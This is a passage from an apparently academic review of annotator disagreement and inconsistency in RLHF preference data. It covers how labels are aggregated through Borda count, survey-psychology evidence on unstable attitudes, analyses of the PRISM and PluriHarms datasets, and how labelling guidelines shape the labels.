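A third possibility is that annotators all agree on 46% of pairs and can't tell the outputs apart on the rest. Asking the same annotators again would not distinguish this from the first population, but collecting more annotators per pair would, because unanimous pairs would be more common in this case.

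| What annotators do | Two people agree | One person agrees with themselves | Five people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone picks the favoured output with probability 0.84 | 73% | 73% | 42% |
| 84% always pick one output, 16% always the other | 73% | 100% | 42% |
| Everyone agrees on 46% of pairs and guesses on the rest | 73% | 73% | 49% |

Real annotators are probably a mixture. For a single pair, let $p_i$ be the probability that annotator $i$ picks A. If repeated answers are independent, a little algebra gives

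$$\text{self-agreement} - \text{agreement between people} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i)$$

The variance in annotators' probabilities of preferring one output over the other is 0 if they all have the same probability, and it grows as they diverge. Suppose annotators agree with themselves 85% of the time when they repeat a comparison, and with each other 73% of the time. Of the 27 percentage points of disagreement between people, 15 would appear even if one person did all the labelling. The other 12 come from lasting differences between people.

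Annotators can disagree consistently without having different values, since someone who misremembers a fact or misreads the instructions may make the same mistake every time.

### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues looked for reasons for disagreement by reading contested pairs. They counted a pair as contested if annotators chose different responses, unless every answer was a tie or a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs were contested, and in HelpSteer2, 24% were. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out pairs with high disagreement, so they used the full set of annotations.

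The researchers drew up ten categories of disagreement from 100 contested pairs in each dataset. Three of them then categorised another 50 pairs from each. The table shows the most common categories, and a pair could belong to several.

| Source of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| A prompt with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
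| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

One prompt told the model to act as a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server as robust and scalable, and the other displayed a command prompt. An annotator could reasonably prefer either, depending on what they thought the user wanted. Another user asked whether gold or silver made a better gift, and received answers of 356 and 53 words. Annotators tend to prefer longer answers, but here they disagreed about how much detail they wanted.

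Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual tastes cause most disagreements, and that more than 75% involve factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) infer from this that fewer than a quarter of the disagreements are pure annotation error.

The evidence doesn't support such a precise figure. The ten categories describe prompts and responses, and none of them covers an annotator who got bored or clicked the wrong button. Most pairs of long answers differ in length or format, so a reader looking for a sensible cause of a disagreement will usually find one, even if the real cause was a slip. The researchers did not ask the annotators why they chose as they did, and the researchers did not always agree with each other about the causes (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58).

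A large number of contested pairs doesn't establish that annotators differ in taste. Four annotators with the same taste, who each picked the favoured output with probability 0.84, would disagree on half of all pairs. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, which is better evidence of differing taste. People who can barely tell two answers apart should seldom produce that pattern, though careless ones might.

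### How reward models treat contested pairs

Developers who have several labels for a pair often keep only the majority's choice. A 60% majority then counts the same as a unanimous one, and the labels don't limit how far training can widen the gap between the two outputs' scores.

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on either majority labels or every individual label, and tested each model on 500 new pairs. The Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels from MultiPref gave the response it scored higher an average winning probability of 79% where annotators agreed, and 66% where most annotators had called a tie. Training on every individual label lowered these figures to 67% and 58%, so the model became less confident even where annotators agreed.

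They also trained a model to predict the scores in HelpSteer2 directly. When trained on aggregated labels, it gave the two responses in a pair scores that differed by an average of 1.57 points where annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 where they agreed on a tie. The average difference was 1.22 on contested pairs, rising to 1.34 where annotators had strong and opposite preferences. A chatbot trained on such scores will learn to satisfy one group of annotators as if they had all agreed.

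Keeping every label would not fully preserve the disagreement between annotators, even with unlimited data, because the gap between two outputs' scores reflects only how often people choose each one. If half of all readers love a blunt answer and hate a gentle one, and the other half feel the reverse, the two answers get equal scores, just as two copies of the same answer would.

Zhang and colleagues trained a model to predict a distribution of scores for each response, so that a wide spread can signal disagreement. The model was better than standard reward models at distinguishing pairs that annotators disagreed on from pairs they agreed on. Its AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.16 higher. A developer could use such a model to find prompts where the system should ask what the user wants.

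The same problem affects benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. Zhang and colleagues found that these judges consistently pick a winner even where people are divided. The judges can therefore penalise a system for asking a clarifying question or refusing an unsafe request, even though some people would have preferred that response.

### Pooling labels is a form of voting

When annotators want different things, a single set of scores has to combine their preferences. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use **hidden context** to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was. They prove that the standard method, which pools labels across hidden contexts, ranks outputs by **Borda count**, the average probability that an output beats the others.

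Suppose 60% of annotators rank three outputs A, B, C from best to worst, 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone answers consistently. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so its average win rate is 0.6. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with C, for an average of 0.7. C's average is 0.2. The reward model gives B the highest score, even though most annotators prefer A to both B and C.

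The fitted scores also do not accurately reflect the votes. With B's score set at 0, the best fit puts A at about −0.31 and C at about −1.55.

| Comparison | Annotators who choose the first output | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60% | 42% |
| A against C | 60% | 78% |
| B against C | 100% | 82% |

No set of three scores can reproduce all the percentages in the middle column. At the best fit, the model instead matches each output's total number of wins. If $p(a,c)$ is the share of annotators who choose $a$ over $c$, then

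$$\sum_c \sigma(r_a - r_c) = \sum_c p(a,c)$$

The left-hand side rises with $r_a$, so an output with more wins must have a higher score. The full proof adds a small penalty on large scores, which guarantees that a best fit exists. It also assumes unlimited labels, a reward model that can give each output any score, and that every pair of outputs is equally likely to be compared.

The last assumption matters in practice. A would rank first if annotators compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared either one with C, or if the developer never sampled C. The winner can therefore depend on which other outputs the developer happened to generate, even when nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

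A **Condorcet winner** is an option that beats every other option head to head, as A does here. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats the failure to choose the Condorcet winner as a known defect that RLHF inherits from Borda count. But B may be the better compromise, because everybody ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. That depends on how strongly people feel, which the labels don't record.

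Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot for college applicants. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather read about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. That helps most customers a little and harms the poorer ones a lot. If the information is worth −1 to 80% of customers and +10 to the other 20%, its average value is +1.2, yet 80% of the labels favour the response that omits it. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that ordinary regression would recover the average if people could report such values as numbers.

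Pooling also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example with three outputs, the 60% who favour A could claim to rank them A, C, B. B's average win rate would fall to 0.4 and C's would rise to 0.5, so A would rank first with 0.6. Paid annotators who never use the product have little motive to do this, but an organised group of users voting in a chat window might have one.

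The comparison with elections is imperfect. As *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* notes, citing Dai and Fleisig, an election has a fixed list of candidates. A language model can produce a vast number of related outputs, and it changes while developers collect the data. Reward models also learn from small samples and generalise from one prompt to another, so in practice their rankings won't match the Borda ranking exactly.

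The theorem covers random mistakes too, since a momentary lapse is a form of hidden context. If everyone shares the same values and makes fewer mistakes on clearer pairs, as Bradley–Terry assumes, better outputs have higher win rates and Borda count ranks them correctly. Borda count becomes questionable when the disagreement reflects real differences between people.

### Noise or information

Developers who treat disagreement as noise try to remove it, with some impressive results. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs for *Skywork-Reward-V2* and trained on the 26 million that passed their quality control. Human annotators checked a small share under strict rules, which required them to use a search engine for factual claims and run the code for programming tasks. Language models used these checked examples to label more pairs, and automatic consistency checks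 filtered the rest.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model based on Qwen3 and trained on the cleaned-up labels averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open reward model in the paper's table, which had 70 billion parameters. Cleaner labels would be expected to help with the many benchmark items that have a correct answer, but the new model also scored higher on the benchmark of real human preferences, by 70.6 to 64.2. This would be hard to explain if the clean-up had mainly removed legitimate differences of opinion.

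The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing disagreement, because the new model also had far more data and a different base model. Liu and colleagues report that further experiments confirm that both careful curation and scale help. Even they gave annotators different guidelines for more and less controversial pairs, so they weren't treating every disagreement as a mistake.

AlpacaFarm tests more directly how variable labels affect training. Dubois and colleagues created simulated annotators from 13 combinations of language models and prompts, and flipped 25% of their labels at random. They trained one system on these labels and another on labels from a single, much more consistent GPT-4 prompt. Human judges then compared each system's outputs with those of an older OpenAI model. The system trained on variable labels won 43% of its comparisons, down from 44% before this training,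 while the one trained on consistent labels won 50%.

However, a system trained on real crowdworkers' labels won 55%, although those labels were far less consistent than GPT-4's. A single crowdworker disagreed with the majority of three others 35% of the time, compared with 10% for GPT-4. Variability evidently makes a system worse, but so does learning from a judge whose tastes differ from those of its users. The human-trained system may also have had an advantage because crowdworkers did the final judging.

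Subasic and colleagues found in a pilot study that comparing replies can itself create disagreement. Their annotators could usually say whether a reply was reasonable but struggled to rank reasonable replies consistently. The team switched to a yes-or-no question for that judgement.

The best practical evidence that disagreement contains information comes from Anthropic's 2022 data, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels. A reward model trained on the mixture gets no information about which instruction applied to each label. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to predict a distribution of scores instead of a single number. It identified responses on which the two goals conflicted, although nothing in its input indicated that there were two goals. When the researchers penalised responses with uncertain scores, the model became much less likely to give the higher score to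 answers to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a system's safety training.

In this case the researchers knew that the conflict came from the instructions. The result shows that averaging can hide a conflict that matters for safety. It doesn't measure how much disagreement among people with the same instructions reflects lasting differences in what they want.

Kraus and Kroll suggest using the type of task to decide whether disagreement is noise. Disagreement over how many times a name appears in a document is noise, because there is a right answer. Disagreement over whether a sentence is sexist reflects people's beliefs and experiences, so Kraus and Kroll would preserve it, after removing as much carelessness and confusion as they can. This is sensible, but comparing two chatbot answers usually involves both kinds of judgement. Annotators may disagree about a pair because one missed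 a factual error, or because one wanted a shorter answer.

Forcing annotators to agree can make their labels less useful. Kraus and Kroll recount how researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote detailed rules for classifying violence on television. The coders agreed closely, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done. The labels were reliable but not a valid measure of what viewers regard as violent.

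High agreement among language models needs the same caution. Jin and colleagues found that pairs of models typically agreed more than 90% of the time on a sample where their students agreed 77–80% of the time. The models may have made fewer slips, or they may share preferences acquired from similar training. One of the three students agreed with each model less often than the other two did, but we can't tell from the percentages whether that student was careless or had a consistent minority view.

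Xu and colleagues argue that developers should preserve legitimate disagreement for its own sake, because it reflects the variety of human values. They want developers to recruit annotators who represent the people the system will serve and to publish each annotator's labels separately. To the objection that a system often has to give one answer, they reply with the example of a court, which issues a single binding judgment but also records the dissenting opinions. For a preference dataset, the equivalent would be to choose a rule for combining the labels for training, but keep the individual labels so that others can try a different rule.

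## Unstable answers from the same annotator

An annotator who judges the same pair of outputs twice sometimes picks a different winner. Averaging more labels can help if the cause is a slip, which is the natural explanation. It doesn't help in the two cases that worry Ghafouri and colleagues, where the annotator had no opinion to report or formed one while answering. Both ideas come from older work by survey researchers and psychologists.

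### Answers without an opinion behind them

Over four years in the 1950s, interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times, about two years apart. Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), reports that on a typical question about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected by chance. He estimated that 18 in 20 members of Congress would have kept their position.

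People's first answers predicted their third answers about as well as their second answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, the second answers should have been the better predictor. Converse therefore proposed that the public contains two groups, one with fixed opinions and one that answers as if flipping a coin. This model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electric power. He put fewer than 20% of the public in the group with a real opinion on that question. The model fitted other questions less well, and for those he allowed for a small third group of people who had truly changed their minds.

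Annotators would give the same answer twice about 13 times in 20 if 30% of them had a fixed view and the rest flipped coins. The rate would be about the same if everyone had a settled view but gave the wrong answer 23% of the time, so ordinary error can also explain it.

| Population | Same side twice | Same side three times | Same side four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% have a fixed view, 70% flip coins | 65% | 47.5% | 39% |
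| Everyone has a view and gives the wrong side 23% of the time | 65% | 47.5% | 36% |

Three binary answers from each annotator can't distinguish these populations, and a fourth barely does. But a researcher should treat them very differently. If everyone has a view and sometimes slips, several answers from one person will reveal that person's view, whereas the coin-flippers have no view to reveal.

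Converse's better evidence came from answering the objection that the questions were badly written. He found people who had raised a topic unprompted elsewhere in their interviews and checked their answers to the standard question on that topic. Those answers were substantially more stable, so the same question worked for people who cared about the topic. This doesn't rule out ordinary error, since interested people may also make fewer slips, but it does show that a question can be reliable for some people and close to useless for others.

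### Preferences formed while answering

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, asked 261 male undergraduates to choose between pairs of bets and later to price each bet separately. Each pair had a safe bet, with a better chance of winning, and a long shot, with a bigger prize. For example, the safe bet might give a 90% chance of \$4 and the long shot a 20% chance of \$20. Students often chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot.

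Lichtenstein and Slovic explain these reversals by how people work out each answer. When people set a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards to allow for the odds. A choice has no such starting point, so the size of the prize has less influence. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic report the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

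Random errors would add noise to the answers under both methods, but they wouldn't make people favour the safe bet under one and the long shot under the other. Asking again wouldn't necessarily expose the problem either. A student could look perfectly reliable, making the same choice and naming the same prices every time, while the two methods still gave opposite rankings. Slovic (1995), in *The construction of preference*, concludes that people often construct preferences while answering. He asks in what sense preferences exist if equivalent procedures put the options in a different order.

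### From surveys to chatbot ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues apply both ideas to the data behind RLHF. They sort annotators' answers into four types and illustrate the types with PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies from 1 to 100. Some people scored the same reply to the same prompt more than once. The researchers found 44 pairs of such scores that differed by at least 15 points and classified each pair.

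| Type of answer | Example of one person's scores for the same reply | Pairs | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: the person has no preference to report | A routine reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: the person forms it on the spot | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
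| Measurement artefact: the person misreads the task or the reply | A reply that merely repeats the prompt: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | Agreement with a political statement about insurrection: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use for training |

The average gap was 35 points. A person who sees the neutral answer about West as balanced will score it high, but may score it low on a day when it seems evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues could think of no comparable reason to change a score for a greeting.

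Ghafouri and colleagues selected these 44 pairs for being inconsistent, so the pairs can't show how common each type is or how many repeated scores agreed. The researchers also assigned the types themselves, and they acknowledge that an absent attitude and a very unstable one can produce the same scores. They classified all 18 pairs about generic exchanges, such as greetings, as non-attitudes and present this as evidence for their categories. But one of their criteria was whether the content gave any plausible basis for a preference, which partly explains the pattern.

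An annotator might give the same greeting 50 at one time because there is nothing special about it, and 100 at another time because there is nothing wrong with it. Their use of the scale would have changed, but not their opinion of the reply. A pairwise comparison avoids this problem because the annotator only chooses which reply is better.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares ratings with pairwise choices in experts' judgements of aesthetic quality. The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at the extremes, 1 or 5, ranged from 10% to 81%. Rankings derived from pairwise choices were closer to the group's consensus. These results describe differences between people rather than changes within one person, but they are a reason not to assume that comparisons are as unstable as ratings.

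### Two inconsistency rates for one dataset

Before narrowing PRISM to identical items, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar prompts and counted a pair as inconsistent if the same annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points. They chose this threshold because it is larger than about one standard deviation of an annotator's usual shifts. Of the 683 pairs in PRISM, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent. According to an appendix, the median PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs.

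Both figures can be correct because they describe different sets of pairs. The appendix uses 43,933 pairs with the same similarity threshold. Of these, 54.9% were inconsistent, which is close to the median annotator's rate, so averaging over annotators instead of pairs doesn't explain most of the discrepancy. Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain how they got from 43,933 pairs to 683, so it's hard to say which rate better describes the dataset.

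The researchers matched the pairs by prompt, so the two scores in a pair could belong to different replies, and neither figure is really a rate of self-contradiction. An annotator who gives a good answer 80 and a bad answer to the same question 40 is rating properly. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 65 had identical replies, and 44 of those also came from the same model.

### The same request in different words

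PluriHarms, the second dataset, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are, from 0 to 100. Its annotators never rated the same prompt twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared each annotator's ratings within seven pairs of similar prompts. With the same 15-point threshold, 240 of 673 pairs of ratings were inconsistent. But some of the paired prompts differed in ways that should affect the rating, so the researchers judged what a sensible annotator would do with each pair.

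Ghafouri and colleagues considered three pairs of prompts equivalent. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's ratings of the two prompts in one of these pairs differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. In the other four pairs, one prompt seemed clearly more harmful, but 7.9% of ratings put it at least about 15 points below the milder one. The researchers interpret the large gaps as constructed preferences and the reversed ratings as non-attitudes.

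A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and it is debatable whether the reactor prompts are. Annotators rated the first prompt 15 points higher on average, so they may have seen a difference in content that the researcher did not. The two prompts on finding security flaws in an app had nearly equal average ratings, 48.2 and 49.3, yet 22% of annotators gave them ratings more than 30 points apart. That looks more like individual annotators changing their minds in both directions than a shared reaction to wording.

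Without repeated identical prompts, we cannot tell how much those ratings would have changed if the wording had stayed the same. A better design would show some annotators a reworded prompt and others the original again, then compare the changes. In a supplementary survey by Ghafouri and colleagues, which also lacked such a control group, two of 15 participants (about 13%) gave equivalent items scores at least 15 points apart.

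### Harm verdicts after filtering

Ghafouri and colleagues also ask whether unstable annotators affect the combined verdict. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and computed a ratio for each annotator and theme with at least five rated prompts:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of a random set of their ratings of the same size}}$$

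A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average than those with ratios above it. Demographics, politics and psychological measures predicted almost none of the variation in the ratio, so a developer couldn't use them to screen annotators in advance.

The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. They report that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The appendix lists 17 prompts that changed when only the more consistent half of the annotators took part, and 11 that changed when only the less consistent half did. It doesn't show how 18.6% follows from these counts. The abstract also reports that filtering moves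 average ratings by over 13 points, but that is the difference between the two halves' average ratings. If the halves are equal in size, keeping only the more consistent one would raise the average by about 6.6 points.

A bigger problem is that the ratio doesn't measure whether annotators give the same rating when they see the same prompt again. Suppose two annotators rate five prompts about weapons, ranging from a history question to a request for bomb-building instructions. One gives 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the other gives 90 to all five. If their ratings vary equally overall, the first annotator gets the higher ratio and so counts as less consistent, although they may have read more carefully. The second gets a low ratio and a high average, and so counts as both consistent and strict. The link between consistency and strictness may therefore partly reflect how the ratio is calculated.

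The simulation shows that excluding annotators on this basis can change safety labels, but not that the new labels are better. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering would improve a reward model. If the stricter annotators just hold stricter views, filtering would remove the other side of a real disagreement.

### Inattention and richer models of noise

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these annotators were paying attention, because PluriHarms had already excluded people who failed attention checks and the rest rated unambiguous prompts sensibly. Carelessness, they say, should have affected those ratings too.

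This is a good argument against the idea that some annotators clicked at random throughout, but a weaker one against skimming, because someone who skims can still tell that a question about executives' degrees is harmless. On that pair, only 5% of annotators changed their answers by more than 30 points, compared with 22% and 24% on the two technical pairs. The researchers also point out that the type of inconsistency in PRISM depended on the content, but they had used the content to assign the types.

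Another objection is that developers could keep the usual approach and build a better model of the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues are sympathetic. They are concerned about errors that follow a pattern, such as a response to certain words or to the position on the screen, which averaging more labels won't cancel out. Developers could add terms for these effects to the model, using behavioural research to choose which ones. This seems right, and it means accepting much of the objection.

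### Repeated and reversed comparisons

Direct evidence on pairwise labels is scarce. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like chatbots to use personal information. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

| Original answer | Preferred the same response three days later |
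|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (59%) |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (74%) |
| All | 51 of 75 (68%) |

The 68% isn't directly comparable with Converse's 65%, because participants could also answer "about the same", and a move to that answer counted as a failure to repeat. In the full dataset, 18% of judgements were ties. Someone who answered at random, with the same share of ties and the rest split evenly between the two sides, would have repeated the original side only 41% of the time, so the participants' answers weren't purely random. But they changed their answers often, even when they had asked the question themselves.

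With ten people, the gap between slight and strong preferences could easily be due to chance. The researchers still kept only strong preferences for their reward model, much as Anthropic's team had dropped its weakest comparisons. That should make the labels more stable, but it also removes the pairs that a careful reader would judge nearly equal.

Reversing the order of the two outputs makes a repeat comparison more informative, because an annotator who always picks the left-hand output will then contradict themselves. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated them again in reversed order after a substantial delay. Their ratings moved by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale, but people may well be steadier about similarity than about which response they prefer.

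The aesthetic judgements in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* may show some position bias. Each expert chose the item labelled A between 53% and 70% of the time. If the labels were assigned at random, the expert at 70% was probably choosing partly by position. If they weren't, A may have been the better item more often.

A developer can also look for contradictions without repeating any comparisons. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) proposes checking groups of three outputs for cycles, in which an annotator prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. An annotator who chooses at random produces a cycle in 25% of groups, while one who has a settled order but gets each comparison wrong 25% of the time produces a cycle in 19%, so the test needs many groups to tell them apart. Cycles can also occur when an annotator switches standards, for example from grammar to fluency. Developers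 who collect full rankings, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, will never see a cycle, because the pairs they extract from a ranking can't contradict each other.

An annotator's explanation of a choice may not show whether the preference was real. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people compared AI responses and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the response they had rejected, falsely labeled as the one they had selected. Of the 50 people, 39 noticed none of the swaps. Some people gave reasons for preferring the response they had rejected, while others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, apparently without noticing the swap.

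The explanation page didn't show the two texts side by side, so this is partly a test of memory. People can have a good reason for choosing a text and later forget which one they chose. But the result does undermine the use of explanations as evidence, because a fluent justification doesn't show that the annotator had that reason, or any reason, when they chose.

### When ratings and rankings disagree

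Preference data shows reversals like those Lichtenstein and Slovic found with bets. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal et al., 2023) compared the scores people gave to individual responses with the choices people made between two responses. The two methods contradicted each other about 60% of the time. The human part of the comparison covered 500 pairs.

Many of these contradictions are mild. People gave equal scores to 40.8% of pairs, so the scores picked a winner in about 59%. Bansal and colleagues report that the direct comparison agreed with that winner more often than not, so fewer than 30% of pairs had opposite winners. In the rest of the 60%, one method gave a tie and the other a winner.

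Ties were less common in direct comparisons, at 30.9%. Some of this difference arises because two responses can both deserve a 5 even if one is slightly better. But the annotators' explanations suggested that their preferences also changed with the format. As with the bets, collecting more labels of one kind wouldn't reveal this, and a reward model trained on scores could learn something different from one trained on choices even with unlimited data.

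### What a 75% preference is worth

An annotator who picks output A three times in four will give the same answer only 62.5% of the time when asked twice. Ghafouri and colleagues' formal framework assumes that someone with a genuine preference will repeat it almost every time, which would cast doubt on whether this annotator has one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same behaviour is normal when two outputs are close in score. In this case, A's score is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1, higher than B's.

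Elsewhere in the paper, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that choosing one output 75% of the time can reflect a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible. Suppose an annotator likes A's thoroughness and B's brevity, but thoroughness matters more to them 75% of the time. Any one label has a 25% chance of favouring B, but the majority of three labels favours A 84% of the time, and the majority of nine 95% of the time. A system that learns to prefer A slightly has learned something true about this person. Ignoring ties, if annotators chose the output they usually prefer 80% of the time on every pair, that alone would produce the 68% repeat rate in the memory study.

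Labels that reflect no opinion would make this preference look weaker but would not reverse it. If 40% of the labels were coin flips and the rest favoured A 75% of the time, A would still win 65% overall, with a score gap of 0.62 instead of 1.1. The developer would waste part of the budget and underestimate how much people prefer A, but would still rank A first.

A weak preference is hard to tell from no preference in a single annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per person, with at least 20 other items in between. Over 20 repeats, a person with a 75% tendency on each pair would match their earlier answers 12 or 13 times on average, and someone answering at random would match 10 times. Chance can easily hide a difference that small, so a developer would do better to pool repeats across many annotators or to repeat each pair more than once. In Ghafouri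 and colleagues' example, repeating 5% of items adds only \$250 to a \$5,000 budget.

The same 75% could also come from an annotator who always picks the left-hand output, if A was on the left three times in four. Showing each pair equally often in both orders would reduce this annotator's preference for A to 50%, while the person who values thoroughness would stay at 75%. Randomising the order therefore turns a position habit into noise that favours neither output on average. It doesn't remove the effect of the task's wording, because annotators on a project usually work from the same instructions, so any effect of the wording shifts all their labels in the same direction.

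## How labelling instructions shape the labels

A company that tells annotators to value accuracy over charm wants the labels to change, so an effect on the whole dataset isn't always a fault. But instructions can also make annotators agree with one another without the company learning anything new about what people want.

### What developers tell annotators

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI asked annotators to consider whether an answer was helpful, truthful and harmless, and told them which to prioritise when these conflicted. Helpfulness came first when annotators labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness came first in the final evaluation. Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's wireless network, and one answer explains how while the other declines. An annotator who follows the instructions may pick the explanation for training and the refusal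 for evaluation. Both are guideline judgements, and neither shows what the annotator thinks about using a neighbour's network.

Bai and colleagues largely left the meaning of "helpful" and "harmful" to Anthropic's crowdworkers. In a passage quoted in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025), they say they hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would repay the cost about as well as a smaller dataset with more intensive checking. The standard therefore came partly from the company, which chose the qualities to judge, and partly from the crowdworkers, who interpreted them. A label needn't match what the crowdworker liked, since someone who laughs at a cruel joke may still mark it as the more harmful response.

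For Sparrow, a dialogue agent from 2022, DeepMind's researchers divided good behaviour into rules, such as not making threats, and asked raters about each one separately. A rater who reports a broken rule is applying DeepMind's standard, and the record shows which part of it, unlike an ordinary preference label.

Dubois and colleagues appealed most directly to personal preference. In their guideline for AlpacaFarm, they suggested that annotators consider whether each response was helpful, natural and accurate, and which one they preferred aesthetically. They then told annotators to decide by their own judgement and "your own preference". They did not rank these criteria, so an annotator choosing between a well-written but false response and an accurate but clumsy one could pick either and still follow the guideline.

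The worked examples leave annotators less freedom. In one, a user asks the system to replace the first verb in "I love surfing" with a synonym. One response is "I hate surfing", and the other continues the sentence with plans to go surfing tomorrow. Both are wrong, but Dubois and colleagues tell annotators to choose the first because it at least changes the verb. An annotator could reasonably prefer the second, since it is irrelevant but harmless, while the first reverses the sentence's meaning. Annotators who learned from this example would apply the researchers' idea of partial credit, even though the guideline invited them to use their own.

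The guideline also affected how strongly people expressed their preferences, but not the preferences themselves. Annotators could mark a response as better or slightly better, but Dubois and colleagues asked them to use "slightly" as rarely as possible. About 18% of labels used it anyway, and the researchers counted those labels the same as the rest.

Some developers also specify what annotators must check. For example, the 2025 rules for Skywork-Reward-V2 required annotators to look up factual claims and run code. Such rules help annotators base their labels on a better-informed impression, and a developer could combine them with any of the standards above.

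### Rewriting a guideline until annotators agree

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) revised their instructions to raise agreement among annotators for *Multimodal RewardBench*, a benchmark that tests how well AI models judge answers to questions about images. They offered experts \$250 an hour, and three annotators judged each item. In pilot rounds, some annotators objected to points that nobody could settle from the picture, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil.

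The researchers responded by telling annotators to count only major errors and major omissions, and by explaining what these meant for images, reasoning and factual knowledge. After the revisions, all three annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a response was correct, up from 61%. For comparisons between two responses, the rate at which annotators did not disagree rose from 63% to 75%.

Some of this improvement in agreement probably came from clearing up confusion, but the new rules also slightly changed what annotators were judging. Under the revised instructions, a caption that reads only "this is a photo of a person" is inadequate, even though it contains no false statement. A long caption that mistakes oil for water but is otherwise accurate could go from faulty to acceptable.

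Unanimity can also rise if annotators learn to overlook small faults and call most responses correct, because they will then agree more often by chance. Yasunaga and colleagues report raw rates of unanimity, which don't correct for chance agreement. They also don't describe a comparison group that kept the old instructions, so practice or easier items may have contributed to the gain.

The final instructions contain a mistake that shows how much annotators fill in for themselves. The list of major errors describes a reasoning error as "fully addressing the question with accurate reasoning and a consistent final answer", which is a description of good reasoning. The experts presumably understood what the researchers meant, since taking it literally would have led them to fail the best answers.

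More detailed guidelines don't always produce more useful labels. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a language model as the annotator. It scored pairs of responses under different instructions, and the researchers trained a smaller model on each set of preferences. When the annotator had to explain its scores, the trained model averaged 41.2 across five benchmarks with general guidelines and 40.3 with detailed guidelines for each task. With neither guidelines nor explanations, the average was 41.5. The researchers suspect that a checklist narrows the range of judgement. But language models wrote the detailed guidelines, so the checklists may have been bad ones. Human annotators might also respond to them differently.

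### Experiments that moved the labels

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues provide clearer evidence of how instructions affect people, because they randomly assigned participants to different versions of the task. They tried to get people to judge clips either by partial return, which adds up the rewards in a clip, or by regret, which measures how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best ones. As in the delivery study, everyone first learned the rewards, so the researchers could test how well each score predicted the labels.

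| What the researchers changed | People per group | Labels moved towards partial return | Labels moved towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the score beside each clip | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Trained people to work out the score | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
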